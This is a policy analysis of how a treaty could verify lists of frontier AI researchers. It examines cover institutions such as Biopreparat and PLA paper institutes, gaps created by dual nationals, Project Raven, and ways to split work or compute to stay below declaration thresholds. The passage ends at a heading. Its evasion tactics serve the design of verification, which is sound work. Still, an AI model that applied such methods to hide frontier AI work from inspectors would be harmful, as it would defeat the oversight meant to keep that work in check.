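An exemption for certain employers gives a state a reason to move its researchers to those employers. Negotiators could remove that reason by covering everyone who does the relevant work, whoever employs them. Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues already tends toward this approach, since it identifies researchers by topic and does not mention their employers.

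Each person would have a single entry listing every post they held, and the state would be responsible for the entry's accuracy. Researchers who transferred to an intelligence agency would stay on the list. An entry for someone on secondment would name the organisation they actually worked for, and a reservist's would show both their civilian and military jobs.

This definition would not help a verifier find anyone, and it might make checking harder, because outsiders can often establish where people work but seldom what they do there. Its main benefit is legal, because a state that failed to declare a frontier researcher at its defence ministry would be in breach of the treaty and would have to explain the omission. An exemption based on employer would make the same omission lawful.

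States would be more likely to accept the definition if they could declare security staff through a restricted channel, separate from the main list. The least revealing declaration would give only a number, such as 40 covered persons working for the armed forces. The verifier could prove that number false only by identifying 41 such people.

Sealed entries like those described earlier would allow stronger checks. Harack and colleagues note that a verifier can pick a small random share of sealed records for the other side to open. If 10 of 100 sealed entries were false and the verifier picked 10, it would have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, assuming it could recognise one. But the state would have to reveal those 10 entries, most of them for real people it wanted to protect.

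The channel would also need rules about who could read its information. Scher and colleagues point to the originator-control principle, under which an intelligence service may not pass on information without permission from the service that supplied it. This works between allies who want to keep information from third parties. In a US–China agreement, however, the recipient is the rival, and a promise not to pass the names on would not stop its own intelligence service from using them. The parties would also have to exempt the restricted channel from Article X's rule on unfiltered sharing.

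A state might not trust the inspectorate to keep the names safe, even with good rules. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks, as a precedent for handling secrets. But such penalties do little to stop outside hackers, who have already stolen millions of the United States government's personnel files.

States may also object to the definition itself, because even a bare count of 40 researchers would reveal that an army has a sizeable AI research effort. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that persuading every advanced military power to open up its AI systems currently seems an "insurmountable hurdle". As a sign of the political climate, they cite the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads.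 They are writing about military systems, but governments would probably guard the people who build those systems at least as closely.

The restricted channel could itself create suspicion. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development. A country that left its best researchers in private companies would put most of them on the main list, while a rival that moved its researchers into the army could put them all in the restricted channel. A cap on the number of people in the channel would limit this, but countries with large military research programmes would resist a low cap.

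Fujimoto and Benz conclude that the time for binding arms control on AI may not have come. They discuss confidence-building measures, which rely on openness instead of agreed limits, as another tool. For personnel, governments might agree to define who counts by the work they do, and exchange only the numbers of security staff, without naming anyone. Sealed entries could follow if the exchange went well. Until then, the verifier would have very little to check the numbers against.

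## Could universities or companies serve as cover?

A state could put a covert project inside a cover organisation, a real or invented institution whose stated purpose hides what its staff do. Unlike a military base, which invites suspicion even when inspectors cannot enter it, a university department or technology company usually doesn't, because outsiders expect to find AI researchers there.

Some cover organisations are real institutions with a hidden programme, some are companies the state creates as fronts, and some are only names that people give when asked where they work. The state has less to fake when more of the organisation is real.

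| Form of cover | Purpose | Funding | Output | Hardest thing to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real institution with a hidden programme | Already credible | Extra money inside a genuine budget | Genuine, but from only part of the staff | Normal output for the whole staff |
| Front company | A business plan | Apparent investors or sales | A product, or an excuse for having none | Independent customers |
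| Invented affiliation | A plausible name | None | Papers that carry the name | A building, colleagues and former students |

A state can use cover to defeat a personnel list in two ways. It can declare the staff under false job descriptions, which makes the list complete but incorrect. Or it can claim that their organisation does work outside the agreement, such as writing educational software, so that nobody expects its staff to be on the list.

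### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid most of a biological weapons programme behind civilian cover. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and producing biological weapons, but it set up no system for checking compliance. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that gave high priority to modern biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The country already had a large industry making pharmaceuticals and dietary supplements, so another civilian biotechnology body looked unremarkable. The Soviet Union then signed the convention, and when it ratified it in 1975, it claimed to have no biological weapons.

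Soviet biological weapons work took place only at Ministry of Defence sites until the 1970s. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) explains that Biopreparat's main purpose was to hide this work behind apparently civilian enterprises. Davis, a former British intelligence official who inspected some of the sites, estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Some were workshops and garages, and others designed fermenters or built test chambers. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, names the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture as older institutions that also provided cover.

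Estimates of the staff differ. Davis thinks the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 at the Ministry of Defence's own sites. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years before defecting in 1992, recalls being responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). The two men may have been describing different years or sites. Even the lower number is more than six times the 5,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues attribute to the top AI companies, although it presumably includes many technicians and factory workers.

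### What the staff heard

Biopreparat had one cover story for the public and another for most of its staff, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. The public story, called the "open legend", was that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 per cent of the work. The story for staff, called the "closed legend", was that the institute studied defences against biological weapons, which the convention permits. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

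The other 4,170 probably did not all believe what they heard. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, scoffed that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. But the KGB, the Soviet security service, told the staff that the United States was doing the same, which gave them a reason not to object. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. *Pravda* had reported that it was in force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban. Two KGB departments in each institute controlled its records and communications, and the institutes used post office box numbers as addresses.

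The deception began at recruitment. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), the Soviet defence ministry offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and permission to recruit 400 of the best researchers. The stated aim was basic research that could compete with the West's. Pasechnik realised the laboratory's real purpose only after it was running. Until then he could recruit people with a story he believed, and a verifier who interviewed him would have heard a sincere account of a civilian institute.

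A state could repeat this at the start of an AI project by hiring people for an ordinary university laboratory and changing their work later. It would be harder to keep them from realizing for long what they were building, because someone who designs the training of a large general-purpose model will know that it isn't a medical-imaging system.

### How the cover broke

Western intelligence services suspected the programme long before they could prove it. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological site, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The British inspector Christopher Davis told PBS Frontline (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that by the mid-to-late 1980s his colleagues firmly believed the Soviets had a substantial secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had too little detail to overcome political scepticism.

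Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, supplied the detail when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described a network that spanned the Soviet Union. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) dates his defection to late October, while Zilinskas puts it in March. Biopreparat's cover had by then lasted about 15 years, since its creation in 1973–74. CISSM puts the period of successful cheating at 18 years, apparently counting from the earlier decision to build the programme.

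That is a very low rate of leaks. The earlier example of part-time reservists used a 1 per cent chance per year that each person who knew about a project would reveal it. If the share of Biopreparat's 50,000 staff with the special clearance was the same as at Vector, about 350 people officially knew the secret, and at 1 per cent there would have been three or four leaks a year. The Soviet Union restricted foreign travel and watched its scientists closely, so a more open country should expect more leaks. But the case shows that a secret known to hundreds of people may not come out quickly.

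Soviet officials kept to the cover story even after Britain and the United States had learned of the weapons program. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow protested formally, and Soviet leaders debated how to respond. Hoffman found the talking points that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, used with his American counterpart that August. They include the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Biopreparat had been preparing for outside pressure since about 1986. Alibek recalls in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that its staff spent several years studying whether they could open sites to foreigners without revealing what the sites were for, and that many of the scientists and managers thought it impossible.

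### What the visitors found

In January 1991 a joint team of 12 British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites over two weeks. The hosts had had plenty of time to prepare. Frank Malinoski, an American army medical researcher on the team, told PBS Frontline that he remembered large rooms without equipment, including an empty cold room two storeys high. Nobody would explain what had been in it.

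What remained did not fit a civilian purpose. One institute that claimed to study immunology had guns on the wall of its guard room. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the team found a dark steel chamber, and when Davis tried to use a torch inside, a host grabbed it and would not let go. The team believed that staff had tested ways of spreading germs there, so Davis asked whether explosions had caused the heavy dents in the chamber's inner door. The hosts said workmen had used a hammer when the door didn't fit.

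When a civilian explanation failed, the hosts said the work was defensive. Malinoski found this hard to believe, partly because of the scale. The United States ran its own defensive research from two buildings, whereas these institutes filled whole compounds, and some of their fermenters were a storey and a half high. The team also learned of smallpox research at Vector, although an international agreement confined the virus to two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow. Malinoski remembers the hosts admitting that they worked with the virus, but Davis remembers them discussing its DNA and denying that they had any.

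The visitors left more suspicious than they arrived, but without Pasechnik's information they might not have understood what they saw. Malinoski lists that information and earlier intelligence first among the evidence that the programme was offensive. The team also met only 10 to 30 people at institutes that employed thousands, so it could not have checked a staff list even if it had received one.

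President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had broken the convention, though Russia has officially maintained since Vladimir Putin took power that the work was purely defensive. British and American officials made further visits in October 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard, the record of the British parliament, but the Ministry of Defence's own biological institutes stayed closed. Civilian cover therefore had a drawback for the Soviet Union, because it is awkward to cite military secrecy as a reason to keep visitors out of a supposed vaccine institute.

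### Institutes that existed only on paper

Some Chinese military scientists have used a much simpler kind of cover, little more than a name. In *Picking flowers, making honey*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Joske (2018) estimates that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. Most appear to have been open about their employers, but Joske found two dozen new cases of scientists who had obscured their military affiliations, at least 17 of whom went to Australia.

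Several claimed to work at the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, which seems never to have existed, though more than 1,300 academic publications carry its name. Joske exposed it by comparing the Chinese and English author details of one paper in a Chinese journal. The Chinese details placed the first author at the PLA Information Engineering University, which trains signals-intelligence officers, while the English details gave the Zhengzhou institute. Joske then looked up a sample of other authors who claimed to work at the institute and traced nearly all of them to the military university.

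The cover was sometimes careless. At a mapping conference in Sydney in 2015, nine scientists said they came from the Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping, a military college that a PLA university had absorbed in 1999. Other attendees openly named that university as their affiliation. Joske could not tell whether individuals chose their own cover or whether it depended on how sensitive their work was.

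Public records can go years without anyone connecting them. In January 2015 Norway expelled a Chinese researcher whose work its authorities believed could help develop hypersonic cruise missiles. His five papers with his Norwegian-based supervisor listed his employer as the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, another institute that appears to exist only on paper. The website of a missile research centre at a PLA university reported that he had won an award for his doctoral thesis on hypersonic aircraft. A court overturned his expulsion that September, and his lawyer said there was no evidence that he had taken part in weapons research with China. Joske found no mention of the Xi'an institute in any coverage of the case, though the Norwegian authorities may have known about it and kept the information classified.

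The figure of 2,500 is much less certain than the individual cases. It is based on a 2013 *People's Daily* report that the National University of Defense Technology had sent 1,600 scientists abroad "in recent years". Joske assumed this meant 2007 to 2013, or about 230 a year, and extended that rate to 2018, which gave well over 2,000 people. Joske then scaled the number up because the university accounts for only about 80 per cent of the papers that PLA scientists write with foreign colleagues.

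Joske also cites a *PLA Daily* article from the same year, whose headline says the university had sent over 600 people abroad in recent years. The two newspapers may have counted different groups or periods, but applying the same method to 600 would give an estimate less than half as large. Joske says that a second set of data supports the higher estimate. Outsiders cannot check that data because Joske withheld it to prevent its removal from the internet.

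Universities have defended the collaboration. In 2017, a year before the study, a deputy vice-chancellor of the University of New South Wales called security fears "entirely unfounded", and Curtin University said its work with PLA experts was civilian and lawful. Neither disputed in these statements that some visitors gave false employers.

The number of scientists under cover could be well above two dozen, because about half of the scientists the PLA sent abroad went on visits of up to a year, and few of those left any trace online. Joske's method also depends on people who publish. The scientists in the study wanted academic credit, but a covert AI team could stop publishing, although that might attract attention too.

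A real university's name is also safer cover than an invented one. Yang Jian, who later became a New Zealand member of parliament, had taught at a PLA college in Luoyang but wrote on his residency application that he had worked at Luoyang University, a civilian institution. He told reporters that "the system" had asked him to name the partner university. A verifier who only checked that Luoyang University existed would have found nothing wrong. The verifier would have to ask the university whether the person had an office, students or a salary there to catch such a false affiliation.

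### What an AI cover laboratory would lack

An AI laboratory would be easier to disguise than Biopreparat. Its researchers would need no blast chambers or giant fermenters. A university group that studies medical images may use the same chips and much of the same software as a team looking for better ways to train general-purpose models. The staff could move incriminating files to another site before a visit, and inspectors would see people at desks, as they would in an honest laboratory.

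A mismatch between the number of staff and what they publish might be better evidence. If 30 of an institute's 200 researchers work on a hidden programme and publish nothing, its papers per head will be 15 per cent below normal. If papers per head at honest institutes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 per cent, about three in ten of them will fall at least that far below normal, so the shortfall is almost useless as evidence. If 85 per cent of the work were hidden, as at Biopreparat, only about one honest institute in 400 would have as large a shortfall.

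A comparison like this needs a reliable count of the staff, which outsiders lacked for Biopreparat because of its secrecy. A personnel declaration would supply one. If the state declared all 200 researchers, the verifier could ask what each of them had produced. If it declared only 170, the other 30 might turn up in the institute's payroll or building records. The state would do best to hide a small group in a large, productive university, which, unlike a front company, has a majority of honest researchers whose output could make up for the group's missing work.

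Papers are becoming weaker evidence because AI systems can now write many plausible ones. A state could also add hidden researchers as authors to their colleagues' work. Other people's use of the research is harder to fake. A real medical-imaging group will probably have hospitals that supply its scans and doctors who can describe its software, and a company with paying customers will have contracts and records of complaints. A verifier should give more weight to these relationships than to the number of publications, especially if some of the partners are abroad.

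Another comparison is between a group's staff and its computing power. If 40 machine-learning researchers have neither their own chips nor an account with a cloud provider, it is reasonable to ask what they are working on, though they might be doing theory or sharing a university cluster. The opposite mismatch, a laboratory with far more chips than its stated work needs, is probably more worrying. But Barnett's catalogue suggests that a small covert team could do useful work with too few chips to require registration under the draft treaty, in a laboratory whose equipment looked ordinary.

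### Honest companies that look like fronts

Some lawful AI start-ups have had large budgets and well-known researchers but nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is an extreme example. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that it had about 20 employees and discouraged them from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles. Interview candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals. The following month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It did not plan to release a product until it had built a safe superintelligence.

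This company looks very much like a cover organisation on paper because it has a handful of experts, a great deal of money, no customers and strict secrecy. The innocent explanation is that it wants to keep valuable ideas from competitors. The draft treaty would ban its stated aim, so it could not carry on unchanged, but a start-up doing permitted work might be secretive for the same reasons.

The lack of a product can also be temporary. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion by July 2025 without having released anything. Its first product, a service for customising AI models, came out that October. A verifier who had accused the company of being cover that summer because it had no product would have had to withdraw the accusation within months.

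Suppose a country has 200 secretive AI start-ups, two of which are fronts. A rule that flagged every company with money and researchers but no papers or customers would flag all 200, and 99 per cent of them would be innocent. If the verifier then checked their investors and chip suppliers, and cleared nine in ten honest companies but neither front, about 22 would remain. Only 9 per cent of those would be fronts, but 22 companies are few enough to investigate one at a time.

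Secretive companies can often pass such a check without revealing their research. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had outside investors, and Google's cloud division had publicly announced a deal to supply it with chips. A verifier could ask a supplier to confirm the size of a company's account without asking what the company used it for.

Confirmation from investors and a cloud provider is much weaker evidence if they answer to the state under suspicion. A government that can invent a company can probably also tell a state-owned bank to fund it and a state-owned data centre operator to vouch for it. Foreign investors, suppliers or customers who had dealt with the company for several years would make it more convincing, but many honest start-ups are too young or too local to have any.

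## Could foreign contractors and dual nationals fall between lists?

A researcher with ties to several countries can be missing from every list even if no state has broken the rules. If a treaty covers everyone who does the relevant work, it is clear that some state should declare this researcher, but not which one. One government might list its citizens, another its residents and a third the staff of its companies, and the same person could be left off all three lists.

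### An engineer with ties to four states

An engineer could live in state A, work for a company in state B, run her experiments remotely on chips in state C, and be a citizen of both B and a fourth state, D. The table shows which states would declare her if all four followed the same rule.

| Rule | A (home) | B (employer, first passport) | C (chips) | D (second passport) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List citizens | No | Yes | No | Yes |
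| List residents | Yes | No | No | No |
| List staff of domestic employers | No | Yes | No | No |

If every state used the same rule, whether citizenship, residence or employer, a researcher would appear on at least one list. But suppose state A lists its citizens, state B lists its residents and state C lists the staff of its own companies. A researcher who is not a citizen of A, does not live in B and has no employer in C would appear on none of their lists. Her country of citizenship, state D, would list her only if it had joined the treaty and listed its citizens.

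State C never has to declare her under these rules, although the experiments run on its territory. The other three states can combine the rules in 27 ways, and 4 of these leave her off every list. In 11 of the 27, at least two states declare her.

A state could also create such a gap on purpose. If B knows that A lists only citizens, it can argue in the negotiations for listing by residence and hire people who live in A but are not its citizens. B could then leave them off its own list without making a false declaration.

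The simplest remedy is to make each state declare anyone who meets any of the three tests. Many people would then appear on two lists, which the verifier could compare. If A declares 40 residents who work for companies in B, and B's list has only 36 of them, the verifier can ask B about the other four. To keep someone off both lists, B would have to get A's help or deceive A as well.

Citizenship is the weakest of the three tests in practice. A government can require reports from employers on its territory, but it may not know what work a citizen who moved abroad ten years ago does.

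### Making every contributing state responsible

Article VIII, paragraph 4 of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers work split across jurisdictions. It forbids parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research, and its examples of assistance include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and providing controlled chips. The accompanying notes apply it to a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third.

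If the engineer's research were prohibited, A would be responsible for hosting it, B for funding it and C for providing the chips. None of them could use the others' involvement as an excuse. D would probably not be responsible, since its only connection to the work is the engineer's citizenship.

This closes a gap in liability, but it does not oblige anyone to declare the engineer, and it applies only to prohibited research. The draft also has a category of controlled research, which may continue under monitoring. For that category, each state is responsible for what happens "within its jurisdiction", so it again matters where the engineer's work takes place. This weakness matters for a personnel list because most people on an honest list would be doing controlled research, since nobody is supposed to be doing prohibited research.

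Negotiators could apply the same principle to declarations, requiring any state that houses a covered person, pays them or supplies their chips to list them. C would then have to declare the engineer too. C's data centre operators would need to know who their remote users were and roughly what they were working on, which goes well beyond knowing who pays the bill. The rule would still miss people who used clusters too small to register.

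### Project Raven

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) used contractors to obtain American hacking expertise. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) describes the arrangement, drawing on a Reuters investigation. In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help run its cyber programmes while it built its own version of America's National Security Agency. CyberPoint got a licence from the US State Department and staffed its team with more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives.

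The licence allowed the team to collect information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE but barred it from targeting Americans. Outsiders heard that Project Raven was defensive, and new employees learned only in a follow-up briefing that its real purpose was offensive. Its targets expanded from Islamic State to foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists.

In late 2015 the team learned that DarkMatter, an Emirati company, would take over. Some members left and others stayed. HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M* reports that three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, became senior managers there in January 2016 after an offer of higher pay and a bigger budget. CyberPoint had repeatedly warned its staff that Americans needed a separate licence to provide these services to the Emirati company,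 but the three went ahead without one.

If a treaty on hacking had required the United States and the UAE to declare such people, an American list based on employers would have included them while they worked for CyberPoint. It would have dropped them when they joined DarkMatter, although they were still doing much the same work for the same government. An Emirati list of citizens would never have included them. An American list of citizens would have kept most of them, but not Gericke, who was no longer an American citizen by the time of the settlement.

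Disgruntled employees, public interest groups and journalists began to uncover the project as early as 2017, and Reuters described it in detail in 2019. Nine former team members talked to Reuters, and Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst who had worked on the project, became a whistleblower. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* quotes her as calling investigative journalism "the most significant catalyst" in exposing it. Other operatives told Reuters they had believed their work was legal because superiors assured them that the US government had approved it.

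In September 2021 Baier, Adams and Gericke agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them, cooperate with the FBI and give up their security clearances. In return, prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the men complied. Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, call the deal extraordinarily lenient. They suggest that prosecutors would have struggled to distinguish the three from the many other Americans who did similar work. The former members who helped the investigation do not appear to have faced charges, which gives people in the same position a reason to talk.

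The first reports came out less than two years into the unlicensed phase, whereas Biopreparat kept its cover for about 15 years. These are only two cases, and the Soviet Union could watch its scientists far more closely than the UAE could watch Americans who could go home. But the comparison suggests that foreigners are a poor choice for a project that must stay secret for long.

Later that month the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would make former intelligence staff report each year on any work for a foreign government. Such a duty still applies when people change employer or country. It would cover few AI researchers, though, because most have never worked in intelligence.

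### The foreign specialist in Iran

On 8 November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a way of setting off high explosives that could be used in a nuclear weapon. The agency said a member state had told it that this expert had spent much of his career on such technology in his home country's nuclear weapon programme. *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011) quotes the passage.

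The IAEA did not name the expert. According to the Iran Times, the *Washington Post* identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist, and found no evidence that the Russian government knew what he was doing. The expert had told the IAEA that he lectured in Iran on "explosion physics" from about 1996 to 2002.

Accounts differ on what the lectures contributed. Global Issues' *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* (2011) describes Danilenko as a Ukrainian who had spent his whole career using explosives to make nanodiamonds (microscopic diamonds). Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) reports that he firmly denied helping to build a chamber that the IAEA said Iran could use to test nuclear weapon components.

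On either account, a personnel list could easily have missed him. The state where he had made his career no longer existed, and neither Ukraine nor Russia would necessarily have known about his lectures in Iran. His knowledge of explosives was useful for making both diamonds and bombs, so a government that knew about the lectures might have decided in good faith that his work was not covered.

An AI researcher could be in a similar position if they taught a course on efficient training methods at a foreign university and some of the students later joined a covert project. Article VIII, paragraph 4 mentions teaching only as assistance to prohibited research, so a general course would probably not qualify. The public learned about the specialist in Iran nine years after he stopped lecturing there, and a similar delay would be too long to help much against a project that needs only a year or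 two.

### An attempt to sort people by nationality

In June 2026 the United States tried to restrict access to two AI models by citizenship. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

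To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality alone.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, including for "deemed" exports. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Access began to return on 1 July.

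The order restricted the use of finished models and did not stop foreigners from doing AI research, but it exposed a problem that a personnel list would share. A cloud provider in state C probably knows which company holds an account but not the citizenship of each person who logs in. If the treaty relied on nationality, C could not tell which state's list each remote user belonged on.

Employers are better placed to know who is foreign. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, so a company that needs licences for this has to know which of its staff are foreign nationals. Dual nationals would still need their own rule, because an American with a second passport does not normally count as a foreign national in the United States but may appear as a citizen on another state's list.

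### Researchers with ties to both the United States and China

Citizenship would matter most for Chinese researchers in the United States. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026, republished from the *New York Times*) reports 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for each person who made the opposite journey. This much-quoted ratio from autumn 2026 is easy to misread as 30 researchers who stayed in America for each one who moved to China.

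*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It compares the number of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with the number of American-origin researchers working in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. "Origin" means the country of a person's undergraduate degree, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American-origin.

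Their other results show that about 57 per cent of the authors had Chinese first degrees and that 69 per cent of those worked in China, which leaves around 1,800 working elsewhere. Even if all 1,800 were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean that only about 60 authors in the sample had American first degrees and worked in China. A foreign intelligence service could probably keep track of a group that small.

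In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS 2019. Of 100 such researchers, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

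Evidence from DeepSeek seems to point the other way. Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3 per cent of the contributors to its papers who had moved between countries ended up in China. But they sampled contributors to a Chinese company's papers, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang sampled people who already had posts in America, so each sample is skewed towards the result it produced. The flow may also be changing. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China.

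If the 2019 group is typical, about 17 in every 1,000 Chinese researchers in the United States return to China each year. American officials could investigate each case, and former colleagues would often know where the person had gone. Staffing a covert project with returnees would therefore be risky for China, because they are among the Chinese researchers Americans know best.

The many Chinese researchers who stay in the United States are a stronger argument against listing by citizenship. China would have to declare its citizens at American companies, which would require finding out what they worked on. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to a treaty that gave China a legal reason to question them. Listing by residence and employer avoids this problem because the United States would declare everyone who works at its companies, whatever their citizenship.

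### Who would use this route?

Hiring foreigners makes the most sense for a state with money and chips but few experts, which was roughly the UAE's position in hacking in 2009. The United States and China have thousands of AI researchers and little reason to bring outsiders into a secret project. Negotiators could treat foreign hiring as a minor issue in a treaty between those two alone, but not in one that included richer small states.

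Such a state would find recruitment harder now than the UAE did. Van Grack and Folio read the Raven case as the start of tougher American enforcement, and they cite a senior Justice Department official who used it as an example of policing the transfer of "human knowledge". But the Raven charges depended on a hacking system that counted as a defence article, and it is less clear that general knowledge of how to train AI models would count as one. Governments can also stop experts from leaving, as China does with some of its AI researchers.

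The engineer in state A could still use this route by working remotely. She could take a job with a company in B without moving house, and neither her neighbours nor a border official would notice anything.

Foreign staff are more likely than a state's own citizens to reveal a project. Suppose a citizen's chance of revealing it is 1 per cent per year, as in the reservist example, and a foreigner's is 5 per cent. Over three years, the chance of at least one leak is about 26 per cent with ten citizens and 79 per cent with ten foreigners. Replacing only two of the ten citizens with foreigners raises the chance to about 42 per cent.

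The 5 per cent figure is invented, but there are good reasons to expect a higher rate. A foreigner can go home when the contract ends and talk beyond the reach of the state's police. Former employers may notice where their staff have gone, and relatives abroad may ask about the new job. The home government can prosecute the foreigner, who then has a reason to cooperate with it. A state can reduce these risks by recruiting people whose families already live on its territory, since they have more to lose by talking.

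All this helps a verifier much less if the home government approves of the work. The State Department licensed Project Raven's first phase, so Washington had no reason to expose the Americans on the team as long as they kept to the license terms. Under an AI treaty, a state might similarly let its researchers work on an ally's covert project and leave them off its own list.

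## Could work be divided so that nobody meets the definition?

A treaty needs a participation threshold, the amount or kind of work above which someone becomes a covered person whom a state must declare. Without one, the list would include a lawyer who read a laboratory's chip contract and a retired professor who answered one technical question by email. But a state could exploit the threshold by dividing a project so that everyone stays below it.

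Dividing the work could appeal to a state because leaving the researchers off the list may then be lawful. If a treaty covers people who spend at least a fifth of their time on frontier research, a state can leave out someone who spends 19 per cent without making a false declaration. Banned research remains illegal when more people share it, but a verifier who comes across one of them has no wrongly omitted name to ask the state about.

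### What a threshold could measure

Working time is the simplest measure, but a state can keep each person below a time threshold by giving them fewer hours. The threshold could instead depend on role, covering, for example, anyone who designs or directs the training of a frontier model. The state might then call its lead researchers advisers, or have a committee sign off their decisions. Titles are easy to change, but the people would still be doing the same work, so what their colleagues say and what their files show may contradict the titles.

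A treaty could also cover anyone with access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or its training code. To keep most researchers off the list, a state could limit access to a few operators, who would run experiments that the others design. If two operators served 38 researchers, the researchers would have to wait their turn, and they would find it harder to work out why an experiment had failed because they couldn't look inside the model.

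The last option is to define researchers by how much computing they use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval and monitoring for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and bans larger ones. Negotiators could borrow the lower figure and cover anyone who uses more than 10^22 operations in a year. Eight H100 chips running at half their rated speed would use that much in about a month. A project that needed 10^23 operations could split its experiments among accounts in 11 people's names. This is easy to arrange, because the person named on an account need not have designed the experiment, but the 11 accounts would be running suspiciously similar software.

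A state can also limit what each worker knows about the project. Someone who cleans text data or speeds up chip software may not know that the work is for a frontier model, and so may fall outside a definition that depends on intent. This works better for supporting tasks than for designing the training itself.

### Forty jobs, 211 people

A project that needs the equivalent of 40 full-time researchers is small by the standards of today's AI companies. If the threshold is 20 per cent of a person's time and everyone works 19 per cent, the project needs 40 ÷ 0.19, or about 211 people. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. It uses the figure from the earlier reservist example, a 1 per cent chance each year that any one person reveals the project.

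| Threshold | Time each person gives | People needed | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 | 33% |
| 50% | 49% | 82 | 56% |
| 20% | 19% | 211 | 88% |
| 10% | 9% | 445 | 99% |
| 5% | 4% | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

Part-time work is also less efficient. In a 40-hour week, 19 per cent is 7.6 hours. If everyone needs two hours a week for meetings and catching up, a full-time researcher has 38 hours left and a part-time one has 5.6. The project would then need 272 people to match the original 40. It would probably still be slower, because a question that comes up on Tuesday may have to wait until Friday, when the person who can answer it is working.

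The leak figures are probably too high for a state that divides knowledge as well as working time. If only 20 of the 211 understand what the project is for, and only they can reveal it, the chance of a leak falls to 18 per cent. The others might still work it out, as some of Biopreparat's scientists did. The earlier estimates of a team's chance of going unnoticed also assumed that its experts would disappear from public life, but someone who works on the project one day a week can go on teaching and publishing.

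A state willing to lie could more easily employ 40 people full-time and record each of them at 19 per cent. It would give up the legal defence but create no extra witnesses.

### The 20 per cent rule for American lobbyists

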